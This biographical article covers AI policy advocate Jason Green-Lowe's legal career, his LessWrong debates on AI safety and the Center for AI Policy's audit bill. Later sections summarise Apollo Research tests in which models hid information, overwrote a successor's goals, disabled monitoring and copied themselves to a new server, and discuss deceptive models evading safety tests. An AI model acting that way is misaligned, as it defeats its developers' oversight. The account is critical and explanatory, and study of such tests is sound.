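# Jason Green-Lowe: from legal practice to leading the Center for AI Policy

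## From law school and legal practice to AI risk, 2010 to 2023

Jason Green-Lowe is an American lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small nonpartisan group in Washington that lobbied Congress for binding AI safety law. CAIP launched in June 2023 and closed in 2025 for lack of money. He now works at MATS, a program that trains and mentors researchers in AI safety and governance.

Green-Lowe came to AI policy through two overlapping movements, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many choose their careers on that basis. Rationalists are interested in better reasoning, and their community grew up around the discussion site LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded the site in 2009, partly in the hope that people who reasoned more carefully would take those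 dangers seriously. Members of both movements worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Green-Lowe said in 2025 that he had been a rationalist and an effective altruist for fifteen years, which dates his involvement to about the time he left law school.

### Three kinds of work

Green-Lowe has a BA in political science from Yale and a law degree from Harvard, according to MATS's *Jason Green-Lowe*. He finished at Harvard in 2010. He also holds two certificates in data science.

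After graduating he worked for small plaintiff-side law firms, which usually represent individuals suing a company, an employer or a landlord. His cases concerned injuries, dismissals, evictions and disability. Some of the injury work was product safety litigation, in which the plaintiff's lawyer has to show that a product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings and that the defect caused the harm. Much of the evidence is usually in the manufacturer's own files.

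Green-Lowe says these years taught him that a law against something often fails to stop it. To benefit from a legal right, an injured person must learn that it exists, find a lawyer who will take the case, prove the facts, and collect from a defendant who has the money to pay. He calls the gaps in this process loopholes, and says he tried to close as many as he could when he later drafted CAIP's model legislation. He says the work also taught him to tell a persuasive story on behalf of a cause.

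In his second job, as a compliance counselor, he advised homeless shelters on how to meet the federal regulations attached to their funding and operations. Such a counselor reads the conditions on a grant, works out what they require of the staff day to day, and tries to catch violations before an auditor does. The paperwork takes staff time away from housing people. Green-Lowe says the experience gave him a "visceral sense" of why red tape does harm, and he cites it as his reason for trying to keep the draft bill easy to comply with.

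These two lessons conflict, because a statute with no loopholes tends to be long, and a long statute tends to produce the kind of paperwork that burdened the shelters. His most useful experience is probably having both enforced rules for a living and helped small organizations cope with them, which few people who write AI legislation have done.

The third kind of work was small-scale data science. He built models that predicted housing prices, fines and election results. He says that he will win no awards for technical innovation, but that he has coded neural networks himself and so understands them well enough to explain them to policymakers.

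Nearly all of this is his own account, and he gave the fullest version in 2025 while asking readers for donations. The official biographies are much shorter. The Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* credits him with more than a decade as a product safety litigator and nonprofit compliance counselor, and adds that he teaches a course on AI governance. MATS also emphasizes his product safety and compliance work, as experience of how laws do and do not apply in everyday situations. Neither biography mentions the tenants, the dismissed employees or the statistical models. The emphasis on product safety is understandable, since it is the branch of his practice closest to AI regulation. But neither biography names a law firm or a shelter, or dates any of the jobs, so their order and length remain unclear. There is older support for his work on homelessness, since he described himself online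 as a lawyer working on it in December 2016, long before he had an organization to raise money for.

### Mass_Driver and the donation page

That description comes from LessWrong, where Green-Lowe wrote as Mass_Driver. The older comments can be tied to him because in 2025 he used the account to post an appeal for CAIP, which he opened with his real name. In the comments collected on LessWrong's page *All of Mass_Driver's Comments + Replies*, he thought that law schools, like medical schools, spend too much time on theory and too little on practicing the actual job. He made a similar complaint about AI governance in 2025, that it had too many researchers and too few advocates. Elsewhere he wrote that American lawyers have to balance advocacy against candor, because they are "not just hired mercenaries" but also officers of the court.

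His first practical project on existential risk was a website. In July 2015 he told LessWrong readers that large charities such as Oxfam and Greenpeace put a big orange "Donate" button on their front pages, while organizations concerned with human extinction did not. He thought the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, read like a CV. Would-be donors to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had to click through three links and then fill out a survey. Green-Lowe accepted that these sites served other purposes, but he wanted at least one that would work for an old friend from high school who had never heard of effective altruism, got worried about the world over a couple of beers, and felt a brief urge to do something.

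So he registered x-risk.com and planned a page with about ten risks on it. Each would get roughly 100 words, a picture, a link to further reading and a button leading to a suitable charity. He offered to pay for a year of hosting and asked other users for text and images. To keep the thread from turning into a debate, he ruled that nobody could give an opinion on which risks mattered most without contributing a blurb, a photo or a link in the same comment.

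The longest run of replies drifted to the price of the metal in an asteroid. A few others criticized the site's banner, which showed a flooded garage workshop. Green-Lowe had chosen it to suggest a serious problem and the tools to fix it, but one commenter had not noticed the water. When someone asked where the money would go, Mass_Driver suggested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research group, for hostile AI, and the US Centers for Disease Control for pandemics. If users could not agree on the best charity for a risk, they could pick one of the front-runners at random.

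This list included AI, asteroids and nuclear war. Green-Lowe took the danger from AI seriously in 2015, but nothing in the proposal suggests that he ranked it above the others or saw a role for himself in reducing it beyond helping strangers donate.

### The quarrel over CFAR's mission

A year and a half later he argued against an organization that did rank AI first, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR was a nonprofit, spun off from MIRI, that taught reasoning techniques in workshops. Many supporters valued it for being "cause-neutral", meaning that it taught people to think and left them to decide what to work on. On 3 December 2016, CFAR announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on improving the thinking of the fairly small groups already tackling existential risk. It argued that AI safety suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a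 shortage of people who endorsed it.

Supporters complained, and CFAR's head, Anna Salamon (2016), replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would still give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even where its staff thought some of it misleading, and would still introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. She also admitted that she had "goofed this up" with two colleagues who joined in 2012 expecting to build a cause-neutral organization.

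Green-Lowe objected in the comments. He had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011 and gave it modest sums each year, but he now expected to stop. He worried mainly about the integrity of its methods. If CFAR officially considered AI risk the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialized with people who agreed, they would face "an enormous temptation" to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported that position. CFAR might then fail to change its mind when the evidence changed. Worse, in his view, students would get a stunted set of tools. Even if everyone were perfectly honest, a group of people who prioritize AI might never hear of techniques that occur to people with different kinds of minds.

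He also argued that it would be hard to tell whether CFAR's work on AI risk was succeeding. Anyone can check progress on climate change by looking up the average global temperature, and someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows that the work is going badly. AI risk has no comparable measure, so laymen could not check CFAR's progress, and experts whom CFAR had trained might no longer be inclined to accuse it of failure.

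Qiaochu Yuan, another commenter, answered that this was a list of drawbacks that didn't weigh them against the benefits. In reply, Green-Lowe compared the gains and losses from further specialization. He agreed that AI risk was a very important cause and had no objection to seminars for AI researchers, but CFAR said about half its effort already went to this work. Going from half to all might mean four such seminars a quarter instead of two, and he thought the loss of outside ideas would outweigh the gain so heavily that full specialization would *increase* AI risk.

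Yuan replied that counting seminars missed the benefit he had in mind, which was coordination. When everyone in a group is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, they can make plans that depend on each other's. If an organization presents itself as neutral, people can no longer assume that shared commitment. Giving up neutrality would also signal how seriously CFAR took the problem, and might persuade others to do the same. Yuan thought these benefits were very hard to quantify, and he distrusted anyone who was confident that they were small.

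Neither of them had a measurement, and Green-Lowe doubted that they could settle the matter. He wrote that each side's preference was unsurprising given its background. He was a lawyer who worked on homelessness and donated to experiments with universal income, and he preferred a general focus, while the mathematicians and engineers who had spent years on AI preferred a narrow one. He was also disappointed, because in 2011 he had hoped that clear thinking would produce rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes. Five years later he saw some happy families, a holiday party, and a couple of institutes whose success nobody could check until too late. A user called Raemon thought this was unfair to the institutes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had held a conference that led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety, and CFAR alumni and volunteers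 had helped make the conference happen.

His argument about feedback held up better in the exchange than his argument about slanted teaching. Salamon's promises partly addressed the worry about slanted teaching, but neither she nor Yuan explained how an outsider could tell whether an organization devoted to AI safety was succeeding. Yuan conceded that there were no obvious feedback loops and said the problem was important enough to work on anyway.

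### Can a partly trained AI be safe enough?

By 2022 Green-Lowe was arguing about the technical problem itself. On 5 June of that year, Yudkowsky (2022) set out in *AGI Ruin* his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all areas, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky called it a poorly organized list of rants, and it drew a long discussion. He argued, among other things, that training alone cannot make a powerful AI safe. The AI will meet "out-of-distribution" situations, which are unlike anything in its training data, so good behavior in training is weak evidence of how it will behave in them.

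Green-Lowe agreed with most of the list but thought this point overstated the problem. He sketched a procedure in which developers would forbid the AI from doing a hundred or so specific dangerous things, such as inventing nanotechnology, sending orders to protein labs or hacking the world's computers. They would train it to generalize from these examples to a broad category of catastrophe and to avoid everything in that category. While the AI was only slightly smarter than people, they would test whether it had really learned the category, study the failures honestly and train it again. He thought this gave odds of survival far better than 0.1%, though still low.

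In the same comment he put the chance of "a million or better survivors" at 50% or more, provided that whoever launched the first superintelligent AI made enough of this kind of effort. With eight billion people alive, a million survivors would mean that more than 99.98% had died. He worried less about the limits of safety research than about the prospect of large, powerful organizations that openly disdained it.

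Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that almost everyone, including Yudkowsky, would agree that working hard enough to teach an AI to avoid disaster has a significant chance of success. The disagreement was then over how hard people would have to work. Another commenter, Chris Leong, addressed this question, arguing that an AI that maximizes something will search for the best available action, so it will find any high-scoring catastrophic action that its training failed to exclude. Catching every such action seemed to Leong much harder than catching 99% of them.

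Green-Lowe, writing as Mass_Driver, proposed replacing the maximizer with a "satisficing" engine, which settles for a good enough result. It would generate candidate plans for a fixed number of cycles, estimate the utility of each (a number for how well the plan serves the AI's goal), and choose at random from those that scored above a threshold. If no plan cleared the threshold, the AI would do nothing.

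An example with invented numbers shows the appeal. Suppose the AI generates 1,000 plans and 200 of them clear the threshold. The developers' penalties have removed nearly all the catastrophic plans, but four of the 200 are catastrophic in ways the developers overlooked. A maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, which may well be a ruthless shortcut. If that plan is one of the four, disaster is certain. The satisficer picks at random from the 200, so its chance of disaster is 4/200, or 2%. Green-Lowe's argument depends on that fraction staying small, and he saw "no special reason" why an overlooked route to disaster should appear in most of the candidate plans.

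Leong recognized the idea as a form of quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the top share of its options, and thought it a good point. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, disagreed. He cited instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference help an agent reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. Plans that work should therefore often involve seizing power. "Satisficers tend to seek power," he wrote. In the example, 150 of the 200 plans might be dangerous instead of four, and a random draw would end in disaster 75% of the time.

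Green-Lowe granted this for an AI that someone "naively" programs to satisfice. He agreed that most routes to a goal will involve gathering some kind of power, and that switching from maximizers to satisficers will not by itself protect anyone. But he thought that he and Turner were talking about different things. His proposal combined the random draw with explicit penalties on most of the dangerous paths, and Turner's point did not make those penalties futile. With the invented numbers, if the penalties rule out 144 of the 150 dangerous plans, six remain beside 50 safe ones, and the chance of disaster is 6/56, or about 11%. A maximizer choosing from the same 56 plans would still pick a fatal one if it ranked first.

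This improves on needing to catch everything, but by less than Green-Lowe first suggested. Most of the risk reduction now comes from the penalties, which depend on the AI having learned the category of catastrophe correctly, and Yudkowsky expects that learning to fail outside the training data. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. At a 2% risk per decision, fifty independent decisions carry a total risk of about 64%. Such a system might be tolerable for a handful of important choices, but it would be poorly suited to running continuously.

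Like the proposal, some of his other comments show a willingness to accept something less than the best option. In 2015 he had been content to choose a charity at random from the front-runners. In an earlier discussion with Charlie Steiner, who was writing about how an AI might learn human values, he asked why anyone had to find the single best set of values when several would do. Steiner agreed with nearly all of this, but pointed out that an AI would be weighing options too complicated for people to check, so they would have to trust it to choose decently. Green-Lowe later showed the same preference for partial protection over none when he argued that his draft bill could guarantee nothing but would still catch many dangerous flaws.

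Before CAIP, he also volunteered for the Future of Life Institute, whose conference Raemon had cited to him as an example in 2016, and for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley.

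## Legislative director, then executive director of the Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

CAIP began with volunteers too. It launched in June 2023 with a team of four. Green-Lowe says none of them had political experience. Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research at MIRI, was chief executive, Green-Lowe was legislative director, and Jakub Kraus was chief operating officer. An early announcement also lists Olivia Jimenez as chief of staff. The first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a quick-turnaround grant program run by the team behind LessWrong.

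CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Larsen thought many AI governance groups were developing ideas and gathering influence to use later. He wanted CAIP to draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction. The team described its aim as giving the government a "stop button for AI". Larsen admitted that some senior people in the field were pessimistic about the project, partly because political blunders could do damage and AI could become a partisan issue.

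Green-Lowe belonged to this first team but was probably not a co-founder. He says CAIP hired him as legislative director. MATS's short biography *Thomas Larsen* credits Larsen with founding the organization, and a CAIP job advertisement on On Think Tanks refers to "the founder" in the singular.

Green-Lowe became executive director within a year. Larsen (2023) still used that title on 18 October 2023, in a letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body. *Release* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), shows that Green-Lowe held it by 9 April 2024. Green-Lowe says that much of the volunteer team quit for other projects shortly after CAIP made its first professional hires in winter 2023, and that Larsen lost interest, mostly for private reasons. A former colleague gave a compatible account, writing that different visions of how to advance CAIP's mission contributed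 to two founding members leaving early.

### Three jobs at once

Green-Lowe kept his job as legislative director when he became executive director. He continued writing and editing the model bill, and he read other people's bills to decide whether CAIP should suggest changes or endorse them. He also managed the staff and recruited new people. Until October 2024 CAIP had no director of development, so he wrote every funding application. He estimated that in 2024 it took about 80 hours to find and recruit one employee and about one hour to raise a year's pay for that person.

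CAIP averaged about six full-time positions over its first two years, and its staff reached ten in January 2025. Green-Lowe had trouble finding qualified people, because the philosophers and computer scientists who worried about AI risk rarely knew Capitol Hill, and few experienced lobbyists knew much about AI risk. He hired some of each and tried to have them teach one another. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for Republican Congressman John Mica of Florida, and Kate Forscey had advised Democratic Congresswoman Anna Eshoo of California.

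He had never formally led an organization before. He read books on management, consulted an executive coach, and reported "overwhelmingly positive" feedback from his team, though he admitted that it is hard to tell when employees are flattering the boss. The former colleague was less positive. Several people had told him that hiring too quickly was probably CAIP's biggest mistake, because it put some employees in roles that didn't suit them and left CAIP short of technical expertise.

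### The model bill

CAIP had posted a draft of its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) on its website by 11 March 2024, the date of the document, and formally announced it on 9 April. The draft had no congressional sponsors at that point, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP meant it as a source of text for other people's bills, and told congressional offices in *Model Legislation* (2025) that they could use part or all of it.

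The central mechanism is an audit. Under the edition that the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced on 29 April 2025, independent auditors must confirm that a company has adequate safeguards against catastrophe before the company can deploy a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and can demand more safeguards or withhold the deployment permit if it isn't satisfied.

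Some developers hired outside evaluators voluntarily. Green-Lowe thought these evaluators had little bargaining power, because a company that isn't required to have an audit can rush them or show them only a preview version of the model. Under the bill, an inadequate audit would block the release, giving the company a reason to cooperate. The audit would also reveal, before anyone got hurt, the kind of evidence he had needed from manufacturers' files after people were injured.

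Auditors who rely on AI developers for business have a reason to be lenient, which makes the federal office important. Green-Lowe's draft therefore gave the office special powers to hire technical staff quickly and pay them closer to what they could earn in industry.

The bill's liability rules most clearly reflect his years as a plaintiff's lawyer. They provide for joint and several liability, under which each party that contributed to a catastrophic harm can be made to pay for all of it. Suppose an AI disaster causes $10 billion in damage, and a court assigns 30% of the fault to the company that trained the model and 70% to a start-up that built a plug-in for it and has $5 million. If each party pays only its own share, the victims collect $3.005 billion. Under joint and several liability, they can seek the whole $10 billion from the model's developer. Green-Lowe wanted to stop developers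 from "delegating" responsibility to business partners with no money, a version of the collection problem he knew from legal practice.

But the bill would let private groups sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages, so hardly any of his old clients could have used it. The high threshold keeps the bill focused on catastrophes and spares companies many smaller suits. The federal government could also sue on the public's behalf when a model creates a major security risk.

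Green-Lowe saw liability as a complement to the permit. The government will never know everything a company knows about its own model, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to act on what it knows even after it has a permit. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, which could cost far more than any developer is worth or leave no one alive to sue.

Green-Lowe, a former compliance counselor, tried to keep the bill's paperwork light. He said in May 2025 that the bill would require the largest data centers to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers are. Chip wholesalers would file a report only if they sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. He wanted the government to know who was accumulating chips and what they planned to do with them, which it had no way of finding out at the time.

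The emergency powers apply when an AI system is causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe did not expect them to help against a loss of control so gradual that Congress could pass an ordinary law, or one so fast that no government could respond. He meant them for cases in between, where the danger from a rogue AI or a reckless developer would grow over days or weeks. Without clear legal authority, he argued, officials might waste that time working out what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalize the whole industry over a marginal threat.

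### From the 2024 edition to the 2025 edition

Green-Lowe called the 2025 edition "more Republican-friendly". It relies more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. CAIP's list of the edition's main provisions includes compensation for innocent parties after an emergency, but omits criminal liability and whistleblower protection, which were on the 2024 list. CAIP drafted a separate whistleblower bill.

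The revised bill keeps the government's veto, but the veto may apply at a later stage. In 2023 Larsen wanted companies to get a license before they could "develop or deploy" a frontier model. The 2025 announcement mentions only permits to deploy. An audit at that stage comes too late if someone steals the model during development, or if it escapes its developer's control, so the bill would have to cover those cases with its security rules and emergency powers.

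CAIP also narrowed the range of companies that the bill would affect. Its first proposal, in 2023, counted a model as frontier AI if it met any of several criteria, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or being trained on more than a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Larsen dropped the token criterion after LessWrong readers pointed out that it alone would cover nearly every open model of the previous six months, including small ones that hobbyists used. The 2025 version exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Larsen had put the cost of a large training run in 2023 at about $100 million, so a company with one such run would have been well below that threshold.

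### Chilson's critique and the moving thresholds

*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in summer 2024, was the sharpest public attack on the bill. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote it and called the bill's 2024 version "shocking in its authoritarianism". By his reading, the new agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and could halt research on a model that proved too competent. Open-source projects would have to identify their users and verify that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". The agency's administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Anyone who bought, sold or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime.

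In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called this "deeply misleading" and made three corrections. The bill explicitly exempted weather models and other benign systems. Open-source projects would pay no application fees, and regulators would have to apply the safety rules without putting those projects at a disadvantage. The emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

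The third correction, if it is right, is the most damaging to Chilson, because the administrator acting alone could not keep the industry closed for six months. The second doesn't answer the charge, since a project that pays no fees could still have to track its users. Green-Lowe called the tracking claim false but didn't say what the bill required of open-source projects instead. His short letter also did not address Chilson's complaints that the agency would be funded by the fees and fines it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose them, and that the bill tried to limit review by the courts and by Congress. Nor did it address his objection to the chip rule. In 2025, Green-Lowe described a much lighter duty than Chilson had, which fell on wholesalers selling at least 100 chips a quarter.

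Chilson also objected to a "one-way ratchet", a clause that lets the administrator update the rules but makes it hard to loosen them. In a 2025 forum discussion, Green-Lowe faced nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill wrote its technical thresholds into law and would soon be out of date.

Any such law seriously risks going out of date. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, a model that needs $1 billion worth of computing today would need only about $1 million worth in ten years. A fixed threshold of $1 billion would then exempt models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

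Green-Lowe answered by quoting the rulemaking clause, which gives the administrator "the power to update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in the relevant section, including the definitions of a high-compute developer and a high-performance chip. The clause mentions improved algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so. He thought it unreasonable to attack the bill for lacking a feature it plainly had. He was right about the text, but his answer makes Chilson's complaint more important. An administrator who can lower the thresholds but not easily raise them will tend to regulate more companies over time, and Congress would have to decide whether it trusted an agency with that power.

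### Meetings, edits and a demonstration day

By May 2025 Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events, 46 mainstream media appearances, 14 research papers and 13 filings with government agencies, all the work of about six people. He also said that CAIP met roughly once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and the Senate. Over nearly two years, 406 meetings come to about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, so he must have meant a fairly small group of key offices and committees, or the meetings must have been much more frequent toward the end.

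There is less evidence that the meetings changed anything. Green-Lowe said that in three cases a congressional office accepted CAIP's edits to its own AI bill. The edits included expanding the powers of a safety office and protecting the financial independence of its officials. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on the 118th Congress passing very little legislation.

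CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for labs that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed the bill. The lack of other endorsers supports his claim that CAIP was filling a gap, but it suggests the bill had little organized support. The former colleague, who admired CAIP's work, wrote that the most straightforward answer about its impact is that "we don't really know".

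The demonstration day in February 2025 was CAIP's first in-person grassroots event. Fourteen university AI safety teams came to Capitol Hill to show congressional staffers interactive examples of what could go wrong with AI. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Someone who had worked with CAIP remembered a staffer calling a demonstration at one of its events "terrifying." Green-Lowe reasoned that staffers listen to their own constituents, and that a coalition of twenty student groups is harder to dismiss as naive than a single group. CAIP expanded the network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but it closed before then.

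Green-Lowe thought it was unfair to judge CAIP by whether a bill passed by a given date. He wanted congressional staff to be comfortable with its proposals before some disaster made them want to act, as the September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. He believed Congress had been ready to listen in spring 2023, and that AI safety advocates wasted the chance because they had no concrete policy to offer. This is a sensible account of how laws often pass, but it leaves donors with little to measure until the crisis comes, which is close to his 2016 criticism of CFAR.

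### Why audits and not a ban

CAIP also asked for more modest measures. In July 2024, with an election shortening the congressional calendar, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. Green-Lowe also supported more money for voluntary standards. He thought these bills would probably pass without much help from CAIP, and that CAIP should spend most of its effort on binding rules that few other groups would openly request.

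He did not call for a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He conceded that a global moratorium would probably protect against existential risk better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP raised the idea with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When it raised mandatory audits, staff invited it back to meet more senior people. He preferred some progress toward a marginally helpful policy to "essentially zero progress" toward the best one.

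When a reader asked what might change this, Green-Lowe guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, large enough to make headlines most days for months. He thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would join.

He also argued that his bill would make a later pause possible by giving the government the necessary data and staff in advance. Without the bill, a government that decided on a moratorium would not know who owned the advanced chips or which models counted as advanced, and it would need at least several months to hire people who could find out.

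Green-Lowe answered the objection that even audits would let China win the AI race. He argued that slowing down hurts the United States only if reckless development will somehow produce an AI that shares its makers' values and China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it pull ahead. If each condition has a 10% chance of being true and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. He thought China was more likely than that to see the danger and hold back on its own, in which case American caution would prove worthwhile.

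The three-week estimate is the weak point in his argument, because an audit followed by a federal review could take much longer, especially in the office's first years. The longer the delay, the more plausible it is that the United States would lose its lead. His partial answer was that the bill's security rules would also slow the flow of American technology to China.

Congress has since taken up both ideas. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes a system much like CAIP's. The government would license the auditors, and every very large developer would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records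 at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter for a possible emergency order. The assessments would be continuous, whereas CAIP tied its audit to a deployment permit. The bill supports Green-Lowe's judgment that members of both parties could accept mandatory audits, though its similarity to CAIP's proposal doesn't prove that CAIP influenced it.

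Two months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The idea had advanced further in sixteen months than Green-Lowe's talk of Vietnam-scale protests would suggest, though two sponsors are far from a majority. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

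Neither bill has become law. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the audit bill went to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and has not moved since. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

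## Articles, statements and letters for the Center for AI Policy, 2024 to 2025

Green-Lowe also wrote for CAIP's website, averaging more than one piece a week. His staff page there lists 53 items from 8 April 2024 to 13 January 2025. CAIP labeled 35 of them opinion, 15 press and three policy.

Most of the opinion pieces argued a point from that week's news. Press statements gave reporters a quotation soon after an event, such as a vote or an appointment. Policy items, such as a comment on the Commerce Department's proposed rules for cloud computing, were meant to influence a particular decision. Only some of this writing reads as personal argument. Green-Lowe used "I" when writing about his first hacker conference, but he often used "we" to mean CAIP. The press statements usually quoted a few sentences from him and were otherwise written in the organization's voice.

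A fuller list, *CAIP work*, continues to 19 June 2025 but does not include authors' names. Green-Lowe or a colleague could have written its later opinion pieces, on subjects such as the Chinese company DeepSeek and Meta's safety framework.

### How fast, and how dangerous?

The oldest item on his page, *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (2024), answers two skeptics. Paul Triolo, a business strategist, had criticized American controls on chip exports to China as a real solution to a hypothetical problem. The consultancy McKinsey had said AGI was decades away because computers could not yet pass the Turing test, in which judges guess whether they are exchanging text with a person or a machine. Green-Lowe replied that AI had already passed such tests for photos in 2022 and for conversation in 2023.

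He then set aside the question of what counts as "general" intelligence. If a program draws blueprints as well as a genius-level architect, he argued, it will transform construction whether or not it is "really" thinking. He thought the major powers could have genius-level military AI within five to ten years, and that within a generation anyone with the right software would be able to press a button and get the advice of thousands of brilliant engineers, hackers and diplomats.

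This version of the question is more useful because people can check it one skill at a time. But he overstated what AI could already do. His list of its accomplishments included driving a car, and a September 2024 essay in Fortune used driverless cars as an example of hype. Investors had spent over $100 billion on them, and General Motors' Cruise division had more people in its remote operations center than cars on the road. The essay concluded that nobody was particularly close to AGI.

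Green-Lowe's article has held up better than that conclusion. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls its cyber capabilities unprecedented. Green-Lowe had predicted the genius-level hackers within a generation, and a good part of that prediction came true in two years.

In November 2024 Green-Lowe responded to reports that AI progress was stalling. AI developers rely on "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model's error rate will fall as its developer spends more on data, chips and electricity. Anonymous researchers were telling the press that these laws no longer held. In *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024), he pointed out that a disappointing model refutes a scaling law only if its developer spent enough to expect a better one, and the companies had not said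 how much they spent. An OpenAI researcher's warning that future models might cost too much to build did not refute the law either.

He was right about the logic, but cost matters more than he acknowledged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in resources removes 10% of a model's remaining errors. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps and leaves about 66% of the errors. Another 10,000-fold increase leaves about 43%. The second improvement is smaller than the first and costs 10,000 times as much, so progress could stop because nobody will pay for the next step, even though the law still holds.

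Green-Lowe argued that even a slowdown would only postpone superintelligence from 2027 or 2028 to the mid-2030s, which he still considered very soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, had objected to this kind of extrapolation a year earlier, noting that the history of machine learning is full of short-lived trends. That is a fair warning about any forecast, but this trend did not end in 2024. In March 2025, CAIP reported research by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, which found that AI's capacity to complete tasks on its own was growing rapidly. Some of the gains came from new techniques applied after the main training run. This partly vindicates the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had talked of looking for other things to scale. Green-Lowe had dismissed that talk as convenient for someone running a small company.

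Green-Lowe's *AI Is Lying to Us About How Powerful It Is* (2024) relied on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. According to his summary, OpenAI's o1 deliberately mis-sorted emails 22% of the time to keep its creators from learning something that might interfere with its goals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to overwrite the goals of its supposed replacement 15% of the time and succeeded 5% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 disabled its own monitoring in 3% of cases, and Google's Gemini 1.5 copied itself to a new server in 7%.

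Green-Lowe wrote that the models "spontaneously" tried to escape human control, which is too strong. Apollo staged these situations to see whether models would scheme, and in most of them it had first given the model a goal to pursue. He also warned of a "5% - 20% success rate", but his list includes a rate of 3% and mixes attempts with successes, which makes it hard to identify the highest rate for a completed scheme against human oversight. Still, in some of the tests, models deceived the developers who had trained them to be honest, which was new evidence for a danger that had been mostly theoretical.

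Green-Lowe wanted the law to make developers hold back a frontier model until tests showed that it did not behave deceptively. The best objection is that a deceptive model would pass the tests if it had learned to hide its behavior. He had himself warned four months earlier that training a model out of dishonesty can teach it to recognize what gives it away and hide it.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about developers. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make AI do what people intend. This is plausible for faults that customers notice but less reassuring about deception, since a company loses no sales over deception that goes undetected.

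### Two answers to the race with China

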